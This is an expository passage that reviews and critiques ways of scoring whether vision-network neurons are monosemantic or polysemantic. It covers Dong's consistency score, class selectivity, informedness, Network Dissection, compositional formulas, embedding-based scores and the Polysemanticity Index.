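Dong and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.0162 for neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, 0.0296 for VGG-16 and 0.0261 for the 18-layer ResNet. A neuron with AlexNet's average score responds as broadly as one that fires equally for 62 unrelated classes. The equivalent is 34 classes for VGG-16 and 38 for ResNet.

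The ecological literature also offers a way to judge $\sigma$. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) points out that choosing the similarity between two species means deciding how many species an equal mixture of them counts as. Under the consistency score, an equal mixture of two classes counts as $2/(1 + a_{ij})$ classes. With $\sigma = 1$, that is 1.76 for classes two steps apart and 1.999 for classes four steps apart. If a neuron for Persian cats and wolfhounds seems to have noticeably fewer than two meanings, $\sigma$ should be larger. Removing the similarities is also a choice, because it treats every pair of classes as completely different. The book warns that different choices of similarity can produce opposite results.

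The averages look low partly because high scores are impossible with the 2017 procedure. The validation set has 50 images per class, so a neuron's top 500 images must come from at least ten classes, and no class can have a share above 0.1. Even if a neuron fired for every image of ten classes, each two steps from the others, it would score only 0.22. If the ten classes were unrelated, it would score 0.1. A neuron whose top 500 images were a random sample would score about 0.003, plus a little for pairs of related classes. If the 2019 averages also use the top 1%, they should be compared with this range rather than with 1.

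### "Level" and consistency

In 2017, Dong and colleagues called their score LC, for "level and consistency". They use "level" to mean how abstract a neuron's concept is, from colours and textures at the low end to objects and their parts at the high end. They reasoned that a colour appears in images of many classes but an object or part appears in only a few, so a high score indicates both a high-level concept and a consistent response.

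As a check on the score, five volunteers compared 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of neurons from VGG-16. They saw the nine images that most activated each neuron, with the responsible regions highlighted, and said which neuron in the pair consistently represented a higher-level concept. They didn't know how the score worked or what the study was for. Their answers matched the ranking by score for 83.65% to 88.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

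This is good evidence that the score tracks something people can see in the top images. However, volunteers who saw a bird neuron next to a colour neuron could choose the bird neuron just because a bird is a higher-level concept, so their answers don't show that the score measures consistency. The pairs were also random, and many were probably easy to decide. Dong and colleagues report only the overall agreement, so we don't know how well the score ranks similar neurons.

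In the example that accompanies the check, one neuron fires for birds and scores 0.17, and another fires for yellow objects and scores 0.05. The second neuron's top images are all yellow, but it scores low because yellow things belong to many classes. If it fires only for yellow things, it isn't ambiguous under Dong and colleagues' own definition.

The 2019 paper keeps the formula but calls the result the neuron's "consistency level" and presents it as a measure of consistency alone, no longer as a sign of how abstract the neuron's concept is. For the yellow neuron, the basic quantity $\mathrm{consis}(n, \text{yellow})$ would correctly be close to 1. But when the list $p$ includes only ImageNet classes, a similar neuron for grass would be recorded under whatever animals happened to stand on the grass. This also affects averages over whole networks, because a network with more neurons for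 colours and textures will tend to score lower, however reliable those neurons are.

### Other scores based on class labels

Precision, the measure that Zhou and colleagues used for neurons named by people, also has a version for class labels. Gale and colleagues take the 60 images that activate a neuron most and find the class with the largest share:

$$\text{precision} = \max_c \frac{\text{images of class } c \text{ among the top } 60}{60}$$

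Precision uses only the largest share from the same kind of list that the consistency score uses. A neuron with 30 butterflies and 30 teapots in its top 60 images has a precision of 0.5, and so does a neuron with 30 butterflies and one image each of 30 other things. Without similarities, the consistency score is 0.5 for the first neuron and 0.26 for the second.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues use a measure based on average activations instead of top images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

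$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activation on the class with the highest mean, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. The result is 0 if the neuron's mean activation is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron is active for only one class. Morcos and colleagues note that a neuron with a little information about every class would get a low value.

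Precision and the consistency score both start from the images that activate the neuron. Signal detection theory, which originally dealt with telling signals from noise, adds two measures that start from the class:

$$\text{hit rate} = \Pr(x \text{ activates } n \mid x \text{ is in } c)$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \Pr(x \text{ activates } n \mid x \text{ is not in } c)$$

$$\text{informedness} = \text{hit rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}$$

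Informedness is 1 for a neuron that activates for every member of the class and nothing else, and 0 if class membership makes no difference to the neuron's chance of activating. All three values depend on the activation threshold. Gale and colleagues try every threshold and every class for each neuron and keep the highest informedness.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

Morcos and colleagues used their measure to ask whether a network depends more on its selective neurons than on the others. They set the activation of one neuron at a time to zero, a procedure called ablation, and measured how much worse the network performed. They did this in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

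Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective neurons had no more effect than removing others.

Batch normalization, a training technique that rescales each neuron's activations to a standard mean and spread, made networks less dependent on single neurons. It also lowered the neurons' class selectivity while raising their mutual information with the class. Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class, even if that information concerns several classes. A neuron can therefore become more useful for classification while its class selectivity falls.

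The result is limited because overall performance can hide damage to one class. If a neuron matters only for Monarch butterflies, removing it barely changes the average over 1,000 classes. Gale and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba in which removing the most selective neurons tended to hurt the matching classes more than the others. A high class score may identify a neuron that the network uses for that class, but it doesn't show that overall performance depends on it.

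### How the measures disagree

Gale and colleagues compared the measures on the same neurons in AlexNet, using the photographs that the network had labelled correctly. They analysed 233 channels in the last convolutional layer, 2,738 neurons in the first fully connected layer and 2,239 in the second.

In the second fully connected layer, 14 neurons had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487, about two thirds of the neurons examined, had a class selectivity above 0.9. Neurons scored much lower on a stricter test. For each neuron, Gale and colleagues took the class of the image that activated it most and counted how many images of that class activated it more than every image of any other class. For the best neuron in the network, this was 8% of the images in its class, Monarch butterflies. That neuron had a precision of 0.97 and a class selectivity of 0.90.

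The neuron with the highest informedness, 0.91, was another Monarch neuron, so its false-alarm rate cannot exceed 9%. Gale and colleagues also use "false-alarm rate" for a different quantity, the share of images above the threshold that don't belong to the class. By that definition, the lowest rate for any neuron was 0.96, mainly because each class is such a small part of the collection.

Class selectivity differed most visibly from the other measures. The hidden neuron with the highest selectivity, 0.94, had no more than 11 images of any one class among its top 100. Another had a selectivity of 0.93 and a precision of 0.01. This can happen because many neurons output exactly zero for most images. If a neuron outputs zero for every image except one photograph of a school bus, its mean is slightly above zero for school buses and zero for every other class, so its selectivity is 1. Conversely,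 a neuron that is strongly active for every class but always slightly more active for one can have a precision of 1 and a selectivity of 0.06.

A neuron can be highly selective for one class and almost as selective for another. One neuron had a selectivity of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was orangutans. Across the three layers, the average selectivity for a neuron's second-best class was only 0.02 to 0.03 lower than for its best. Class selectivity can therefore fail to identify ambiguous neurons, because they can score high on it too.

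Across all neurons, precision correlated at 0.38 with class selectivity and at only 0.15 with maximum informedness. Gale and colleagues also counted the classes among each neuron's top 100 images. This count is a crude form of the consistency score, except that a higher count means lower consistency. It correlated at −0.68 with precision but only −0.22 with maximum informedness. They didn't test the consistency score itself, but it probably behaves much like precision.

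Other networks gave similar results. Gale and colleagues tested neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had identified as bus detectors, using 100,000 images that included 300 photographs of buses. One VGG-16 neuron was active for 99% of the buses but also for 49% of the other images, and 53 of the 100 images that activated it most showed buses. It makes the opposite error to the Monarch neuron in *How a neuron in an image classifier gets its name*, which did not respond to some butterflies. The percentages for the bus neuron count any activation above zero, though, and its mean activation was about ten times higher for buses than for other images.

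Gale and colleagues concluded that precision and class selectivity give misleadingly high estimates, that signal-detection measures are better, and that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers. They add that how selective a neuron must be to count as an object detector is a question of terminology.

### Whether misses matter

Precision gives a high estimate for the Monarch neurons mainly because it doesn't depend on how often they miss a Monarch. Neither does the consistency score. Both use the probability of a class given that the neuron fires, so images for which it doesn't fire have no effect. If one neuron fires for 60 of the 1,241 Monarchs and another for all of them, and neither fires for anything else, both have a consistency score of 1.

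The consistency score has a good defense against this objection. A neuron that detects part of an object need not fire for every image of that object, so a low hit rate for the class isn't necessarily a fault. For example, a bird-head neuron should not fire when a branch hides the bird's head. The relevant hit rate is the one for the part, $\Pr(x \text{ activates } n \mid x \text{ contains a bird head})$, which we can't calculate from class labels alone. One could still test this explanation by looking at the bird images that fail to activate the neuron. If the heads are clearly visible in those images, the explanation fails.

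Misses also matter less for ambiguity than for naming. Dong and colleagues define an ambiguous neuron by what makes it fire, so their score covers the right kind of error, which is firing for other classes. Informedness is a reasonable test of whether a neuron detects a class, but a poor test of whether it detects only that class. Suppose a neuron fires for every Monarch, for every image of one other class of the same size, and for nothing else. Its hit rate for Monarchs is 1 and its false-alarm rate is 1,241 out of about 720,000, or 0.002, so its informedness is 0.998. Yet half of the images that activate the neuron show something else, so its precision and consistency score would both be about 0.5.

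Anyone who uses the name to explain a network's decisions needs to know about both errors. If the bird-head neuron is inactive, a high consistency score is no reason to conclude that the image contains no bird head.

### Testing the measures against each other

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examine this trade-off for 18 measures of how well a concept describes a neuron. They start with six pictures, two of dogs and the others of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires only for the dogs and the cat. The right name is "pet". If the measure is the share of images firing the neuron that contain the concept, "animal" scores as high as "pet", because all those images show animals. If the measure is the hit rate, "dog" and "cat" score as high as "pet", because the neuron fires for both dogs and the cat.

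They turned the example into two tests, which start from a correct concept for a neuron and change its labels at random:

- The missing labels test removes the label from half of the images that have it. The concept is now too narrow, so the score should fall.
- The extra labels test adds the label to other images until about twice as many have it. The concept is now too broad, so again the score should fall.

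A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real neurons in vision and language models, and on ideal neurons whose activations matched a concept exactly. These are some of the results for real neurons:

| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activating images with the concept | 98.7% | 0% |
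| Hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Average of hit rate and true-negative rate | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Zhou and Gale call the measure in the first row precision, while Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall because they use the concept to predict the neuron's activation. This measure can never pass the extra labels test, since adding labels cannot reduce the number of activating images that have the concept's label. The third row is equivalent to informedness, which is twice that average minus 1. Informedness, the measure that Gale and colleagues recommend, therefore fails as well, for the reason the neuron with two classes illustrates. If a concept is rare, images wrongly left out of it are a tiny fraction of all the images not labelled with it, so they barely change the false-alarm rate.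 The difference in mean activation is the numerator of class selectivity, though the tests didn't include class selectivity itself.

Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and AUPRC. Intersection over union is the number of images that both activate the neuron and contain the concept, divided by the number that do either. AUPRC summarizes both kinds of error over all thresholds. Oikarinen and colleagues call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for instance, passes both but changes if one adds a constant to all of a neuron's activations.

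For ambiguity, the missing labels test matters more than the extra labels test. If a neuron fires for cats or cars and someone names it "cat", the name is too narrow, which is the error in the missing labels test. The share of activating images detects this error almost every time, which supports basing the consistency score on that share. The score still has a form of the extra labels problem, though. Merging two classes into a broader one can never lower the sum of squared shares, since $(p_1 + p_2)^2$ is at least $p_1^2 + p_2^2$. With one class called "thing", every neuron would score 1. Scores from datasets with different sets of classes are therefore not comparable.

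Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, each of which represents one class. They scored every combination of neuron and concept and checked whether the correct combinations scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation reached 0.88, the F1 score 0.81 and the share of activating images 0.67. It is less certain that this ranking holds for hidden layers, where the correct concept for each neuron is unknown. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) similarly notes that metrics comparing a neuron's description with its class label work in the final layer but cannot assess descriptions of neurons in the layer before it.

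### Looking beyond the top images

Calculating a correlation requires judgments about images that don't activate the neuron strongly, and these are expensive if people make them. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that labelling every image for one neuron and one description would cost about $600 with three raters per image. This cost helps explain why human studies, including the check of the consistency score, usually show only the images that activate the neuron most strongly.

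Rater errors are another obstacle. In a trial with five ResNet neurons that had clear concepts, such as "lizard", paid raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If only one image in a thousand shows a concept, a single rater would wrongly report it in about 130 of the others. Oikarinen and colleagues cut the cost of the estimate by a factor of about 150 with two changes. They used another model to choose the most informative images, correcting for the unequal chances of selection, and they combined the ratings according to how reliable they were. No comparable check exists for the consistency score, which has been compared with human judgment only on each neuron's nine top images.

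Some evaluations generate images of rare concepts instead of searching for them. *LINE* (2026) describes one such benchmark, CoSy, which compares a neuron's response to generated pictures of a concept with its response to ordinary photographs. One of its two scores is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a random photograph does, and the other is based on the difference in mean activation. Both kinds of score failed the missing labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that these scores suit generated images because some of the ordinary photographs may contain the concept without a label, but that they favour names that are too narrow and shouldn't be used alone.

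The choice of activations may matter a lot, judging by a result from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sparse combination of many learned directions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested a shortcut for judging whether these directions respond to one concept each. The shortcut combines the number of directions that never activate, the sparsity of the activations and the error in reconstructing the layer. Across autoencoders, its rank correlation with a direct measure of monosemanticity was 0.71 for the strongest activations but only 0.36 for the full range. These figures don't transfer to the consistency score, because the autoencoders were for language models and the shortcut isn't based on classes. But they are a reason to calculate that score at several thresholds instead of only for the top 1% of images.

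## Scoring a neuron without relying on class labels

ImageNet's class labels apply to whole photographs, so a fairer measure would look only at the region that activates a neuron. Researchers have done this by having people label the contents of every region in advance or by having a second neural network compare the regions.

### Labels for every pixel

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". Its 1,197 concepts include scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels cover a whole image, but the other labels mark exact pixels. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

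Network Dissection compares these labels with a neuron's activations in four steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask, $M(x)$.
4. Compare the mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels labelled with concept $c$.

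The comparison uses intersection over union, counted in pixels instead of images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The result is 1 if the mask and the concept match exactly and 0 if they never overlap. The sums leave out images with no labels of the same category as $c$, because the original datasets don't all have the same kinds of labels.

Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep only the one with the highest IoU. They score a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts with at least one detector. Other cut-offs changed how many detectors they found but not how the networks ranked.

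How strict a cut-off of 0.04 is depends on how many pixels the concept covers. The mask covers only about 0.5% of the pixels, so for a concept that covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if the whole mask lies on the concept. For a concept that covers more than 12.5%, no neuron can pass. But if the concept also covers 0.5%, a neuron passes when just 8% of its mask lies on the concept.

A detector can therefore be badly ambiguous. Suppose half of a neuron's mask lies on cats and half on cars, and cats and cars each cover 0.5% of the pixels. The neuron's IoU is 0.33 for both "cat" and "car", far above the cut-off, but it gets only one of the two names. The IoU for "cat" would be the same if the other half of the mask were spread over a hundred different things, or over something Broden has no label for.

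Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one neuron can detect several concepts, and they show a neuron in GoogLeNet that fires for both horses and dogs. One label per neuron is enough for their purpose of counting the concepts that a layer separates. Keeping every label above the cut-off wouldn't be enough to identify ambiguous neurons, since a neuron that detects the legs of black cats could exceed the cut-off for "cat", "leg" and "black" without being ambiguous.

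### Neurons against random directions

Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to test Szegedy and colleagues' claim that random mixtures of neurons are as meaningful as single neurons. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, so that each new channel was a mixture of all the original ones. The rotated channels contained 80% fewer unique detectors than the originals, and smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

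The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the number of detectors should have stayed about the same. The result is better evidence than rows of pictures, since people labelled the concepts before anyone looked at the neurons. But it comes from one layer of one network, and it shows only that neurons match concepts more often than random directions do. It doesn't show that each neuron matches only one concept.

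Bau and colleagues also widened the layer. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 channels and trained the network on scenes again. Its accuracy was about the same, and it had many more unique detectors. The number did not rise much further with 1,024 or 2,048 channels. This might mean that a shortage of neurons is not the only reason for mixed neurons, but there are other possible explanations. The network may have run out of concepts that help to recognize scenes, as Bau and colleagues suggest, or Broden may lack labels for the additional concepts.

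Batch normalization significantly reduced the number of detectors, which fits Morcos and colleagues' finding that it lowers class selectivity. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets a network rotate its directions more easily during training.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) questions these results. Even in ResNet, where Bau and colleagues found the most detectors, it notes that only a small fraction of neurons have an IoU above 0.04 with any concept, and that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any neuron. It also argues that overlap does not show whether the network uses a neuron to recognize the concept. A low IoU is also hard to interpret, because a neuron that responds consistently to something without a label scores as low as one that responds to everything.

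The names Network Dissection gives neurons don't always match what those neurons respond to in other images. Gale and colleagues tested neurons it had identified as bus neurons, and none of the three with the highest IoU reached a precision of 0.75 on ImageNet photographs. According to *CoSy* (2024), the method also needs images with labelled regions and works mainly for convolutional neurons.

### Describing a mixed neuron with a formula

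*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the masks and the IoU but replaced the single label with a logical formula. In the example above, "cat OR car" covers 1% of the pixels and includes the neuron's whole mask, so its IoU is 0.5, against 0.33 for either concept alone. The formula describes the neuron better and reveals the second concept.

There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use a beam search. They start with the ten concepts with the highest IoU, combine each with every other concept using AND, OR and NOT, and keep the ten best results. They repeat this until the formulas reach a maximum length. Because the search discards everything else at each step, it can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this by splitting the IoU into simpler quantities that can be analysed separately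 and together give the same value.

Mu and Andreas applied their method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per neuron to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase is expected, since a longer formula can always do at least as well as a shorter one, and most of the mismatch remains even with the long formulas.

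Here are four of the neurons, with Mu and Andreas's own verdict on each:

| Neuron | Best single concept | Best formula with three concepts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard (0.057) | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field (0.127) | fields of plants |
| 21 | bookcase (0.063) | bookcase OR fire station OR book (0.098) | polysemantic |
| 18 | badlands (0.047) | badlands OR conifer forest OR slot machine (0.072) | polysemantic |
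| 32 | red (0.045) | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring (0.058) | red things |

The formula alone is not enough to tell whether a neuron is ambiguous. The fire station, bullring and boxing ring in neuron 32's formula share the colour red, though they sound as unrelated as a bookcase and a fire station. Another neuron, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", detects vertical rails, which have no label in Broden.

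So Mu and Andreas looked at the images themselves for 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged 40 of them, or 31%, to be polysemantic. Of the other 88, 50 responded to things with related names and 10 to a narrower version of one concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28, like the rail detector, responded to things that look alike but whose names have no obvious connection. Someone judging by the names alone would have called those 28 polysemantic too, raising the share to 53%.

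The formulas also predict some mistakes. One neuron that contributes to the label "clean room" also detects ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks didn't make this mistake, so it probably came from that network's particular mixture of concepts. Examples like this one were hand-picked, but they show that a second concept in a neuron can change the network's answer.

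### Comparing the images with a second network

Nobody can label everything a neuron might respond to, so an alternative is to use an encoder, a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The best-known encoder, CLIP, was trained on images and their captions, so it can also compare an image with text.

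Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, use an encoder to calculate a MonoSemanticity score. For images $n$ and $m$, let $s_{nm}$ be the similarity of their embeddings. Let $\tilde a_n$ be the neuron's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest activation in the dataset is 0 and its highest is 1. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the neuron:

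$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. This must be a mistake, because a neuron active for only a few images would always score close to zero under it, and the paper reports scores of up to 1.00 for such neurons.

A high score means that the encoder produces similar representations for the images that excite the neuron. The score is a version of Dong and colleagues' consistency score that compares single images instead of classes and uses the encoder's similarity instead of WordNet distance. It needs no labels or threshold. When people compared two neurons by their top 16 images, they picked the higher-scoring neuron as the more focused one in 79% of cases.

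Pach and colleagues used the score to compare neurons in CLIP with directions learned by sparse autoencoders. They measured similarity with a different encoder, DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. In each of the five layers they tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best direction scored at least 0.57 when the autoencoder had as many directions as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. In the last layer, about 90% of the directions in an autoencoder the same size as the layer scored higher than the original neurons.

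The gap is partly an effect of the rescaling. Suppose 1% of the images show parrots, and the encoder represents them all identically, with nothing in common with any other image. A neuron with an activation of 1 for parrots and 0 for everything else has a score of 1. If its activation for everything else is 0.5 instead, its score drops to 0.0004, although its top images are the same. The original neurons are much closer to the second case. Their activations can be negative, so an ordinary image falls somewhere in the middle of the rescaled range, while a sparse autoencoder sets most activations to exactly zero.

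The original neurons were also easy to beat. They come from places in CLIP where the network does not process each neuron separately, so we would expect them to respond to a mix of concepts, based on Elhage and colleagues' argument about rotations. The comparison is good evidence that sparse autoencoders find cleaner directions in these layers, but weaker evidence about neurons in a convolutional network.

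An autoencoder that could use only one direction per image produced more focused directions, but it reconstructed 31.3% of the variation in the layer's activations, while one that could use 20 directions per image reconstructed 66.8%.

### Clarity and polysemanticity

A single average can't distinguish a neuron with two clear meanings from a neuron with one vague meaning. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues therefore treat clarity and polysemanticity as separate properties in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025).

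SemanticLens starts with the images that activate a neuron most and crops each to the part responsible. An encoder such as CLIP turns the crops into embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and their average represents the neuron:

$$\vartheta = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i$$

In ImageNet experiments, this average stabilized by $m = 30$. Because every neuron has a position in the encoder's space, researchers can search a network for neurons that match a phrase, or check whether a skin-cancer classifier relies on the signs doctors look for.

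Clarity describes how easy it is to see a common theme in the crops. The average similarity between pairs of crops expresses this:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} s(v_i, v_j)$$

Polysemanticity describes whether the crops have several themes. To measure it, one can sort them into groups, average the embeddings in each group and see how far apart the averages are. With two groups this gives

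$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - s(\vartheta_1, \vartheta_2).$$

Suppose a neuron's 30 crops are 15 cats and 15 cars. Two crops of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, and a cat and a car have a similarity of 0.3, so the neuron's clarity is 0.59. A second neuron has one vague theme, and any two of its crops have a similarity of 0.59, so its clarity is also 0.59. But the polysemanticity is 0.67 for the first neuron and only 0.04 for the second, because splitting the second neuron's crops into two groups produces two nearly identical averages.

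The example also shows a weakness of representing each neuron by one average. For the cat-and-car neuron, $\vartheta$ lies halfway between cats and cars, and might be closer to some third concept than to either. The polysemanticity score can flag neurons whose averages are unreliable.

### The Polysemanticity Index

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) combines an encoder with class labels and text. Its index is meant to be high when the images that most activate a neuron fall into distinct groups that are easy to name. Gupta and Kumar applied it to a 50-layer ResNet, using images from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

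For each neuron they take the 50 image patches that activate it most and embed them with CLIP. A standard clustering method, K-means, then sorts the embeddings into two, three, four or five groups. To decide which number of groups fits best, Gupta and Kumar use the silhouette. For one patch it is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is the patch's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 if they run into each other. The index has three components:

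- $S$ is the average silhouette for the best number of groups.
- $Q$ measures how well the groups match the class labels of the images. It is the mutual information between group and class, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- $D$ measures how clearly CLIP can name each group. Gupta and Kumar compare the group's average embedding with 1,602 short texts and subtract the second-best similarity from the best. $D$ is the average of this gap over the groups.

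Each component can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compare it with 20 randomized versions. They calculate how many standard deviations the real value lies above the randomized mean and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three calibrated values:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat S \cdot \hat Q \cdot \hat D$$

The index is the product of three values, so a neuron needs to do well on all of them to get a high index. A neuron at chance level on all three has an index of $0.5^3 = 0.125$.

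### Problems with the calibration

Gupta and Kumar use AUROC to measure how well the index separates real neurons from randomized data. AUROC is the probability that a real neuron has a higher index than a randomized one when both are chosen at random, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.940 | 0.987 |
| $\hat S$ alone | 0.960 | 1.000 |
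| $\hat Q$ alone | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| $\hat D$ alone | 0.820 | 0.874 |

The paper's text also gives 0.599 for the full index in layer 4, but its introduction gives about 0.99, which is consistent with 0.987.

The calibration of $S$ cannot work as described. Gupta and Kumar produce randomized versions by rotating the 50 embeddings at random, which they say destroys any grouping. But the silhouette depends only on the distances between embeddings, and a rotation leaves every distance unchanged. The randomized mean should therefore equal the real value, and $\hat S$ should be 0.5 for every neuron.

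Bau and colleagues' rotation was a real test because they rotated the neurons and then checked which parts of the images activated each new direction. Gupta and Kumar rotate the space but keep the same 50 patches, rather than finding the patches that activate each new direction.

The source of the perfect score for $\hat S$ is therefore unclear. K-means starts from random points and can give slightly different groups each time. The randomized values would then differ by tiny amounts, and dividing by their very small standard deviation could turn a negligible difference into a large one. Alternatively, the code may not do what the paper describes. A better comparison would use artificial embeddings with the same overall spread but in a single cloud.

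Even with a sound calibration, a better-than-chance score would not show that a neuron is polysemantic. Nearly every neuron in layer 4 looks different from random data (AUROC 0.987), including channel 1721, which fires consistently for dog faces. Its patches still form small groups by pose, and the clustering has to divide them into at least two groups even if there is no reason to split them.

No component directly measures whether the groups are unrelated. $D$ compares each group with a list of texts, but not with the other groups, so it is high if a neuron's patches fall into two groups and "dog" is clearly the best name for both. $Q$ is high if one group contains beagles and the other poodles, because these are different classes. Only $S$ depends on the distance between groups, and it is the only component whose calibration fails.

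### Depth and patch swaps

Gupta and Kumar found that the index rises with depth. The median neuron in layer 4 had a higher index than three quarters of the neurons in layer 3. They conclude that polysemanticity emerges as networks form more abstract representations.

A simpler explanation is that the deeper neurons are easier to name. Gupta and Kumar report that the top neurons in layer 3 respond to textures such as fur or stripes, which appear in many classes, while those in layer 4 respond to things like dog faces and car wheels. A neuron that fires for both fur and latticework is mixed, but its groups would not match class labels well, so it would get a low $Q$. Like Dong and colleagues' consistency score, the index partly measures how abstract a neuron's concepts are.

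Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the groups affect the neuron's activation. They chose ten neurons in layer 4 with a high index, replaced the image patch that most activated each neuron, and measured the change in activation. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range. A patch from the neuron's other group or from an unrelated neuron lowered it significantly. Putting a patch from the same group elsewhere in the image made almost no difference.

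This shows that the neurons respond differently to the two groups, but it is strange evidence for polysemanticity. If a neuron fires for both cats and cars, replacing a cat with a car should leave its activation high. Every patch in the other group is among the 50 that excite the neuron most, so it should keep the activation much higher than a patch from an unrelated neuron would. The activation may drop because these patches excite the neuron only in their original surroundings. Gupta and Kumar treat the other group as a control, but for a neuron with two meanings it is the most important test. They also didn't test any neurons with a low index for comparison.

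The index is not very stable either. Gupta and Kumar recalculated it with the top 40 patches instead of the top 50. All 40 are among the original 50, but the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only about 0.42. With the top 10 it was 0.21. When they calculated $D$ for 200 neurons with a different text encoder, the rank correlation with the original values was also about 0.21, so how easy a neuron is to name may depend on the encoder.

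For now, the index is more useful for choosing neurons for a person to inspect than for comparing layers or networks. Gupta and Kumar recommend looking at the three components separately, which seems wise.

### What the encoder and the top images leave out

The choice of encoder affects all of these embedding-based scores, much as $\sigma$ affects the consistency score. An encoder trained with captions may place a lemon and a tennis ball far apart, while one trained on images alone may place them close together. A neuron that detects small, yellow, round things could then score as ambiguous with the first encoder and consistent with the second. The encoder's effect is harder to work out than that of $\sigma$, because how it measures similarity depends on millions of weights.

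Most of the scores also ignore moderate activations. Gupta and Kumar use 50 patches per neuron, and Dreyer and colleagues use about 30 crops. AlexNet's Monarch neuron, number 1199, was active for roughly 120,000 of the photographs that Gale and colleagues tested, so its top 60 images are one in 2,000 of those that activated it. Its mean activation for Monarchs was 39, against a maximum of 95, so a typical Monarch photograph ranks far below the top images.

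Strong activations have the largest effect on the next layer, which is a reason to start with them, but the network also uses the weaker ones, which are far more common. If a neuron responds strongly to butterflies and half as strongly to a thousand other things, its top images show only butterflies.

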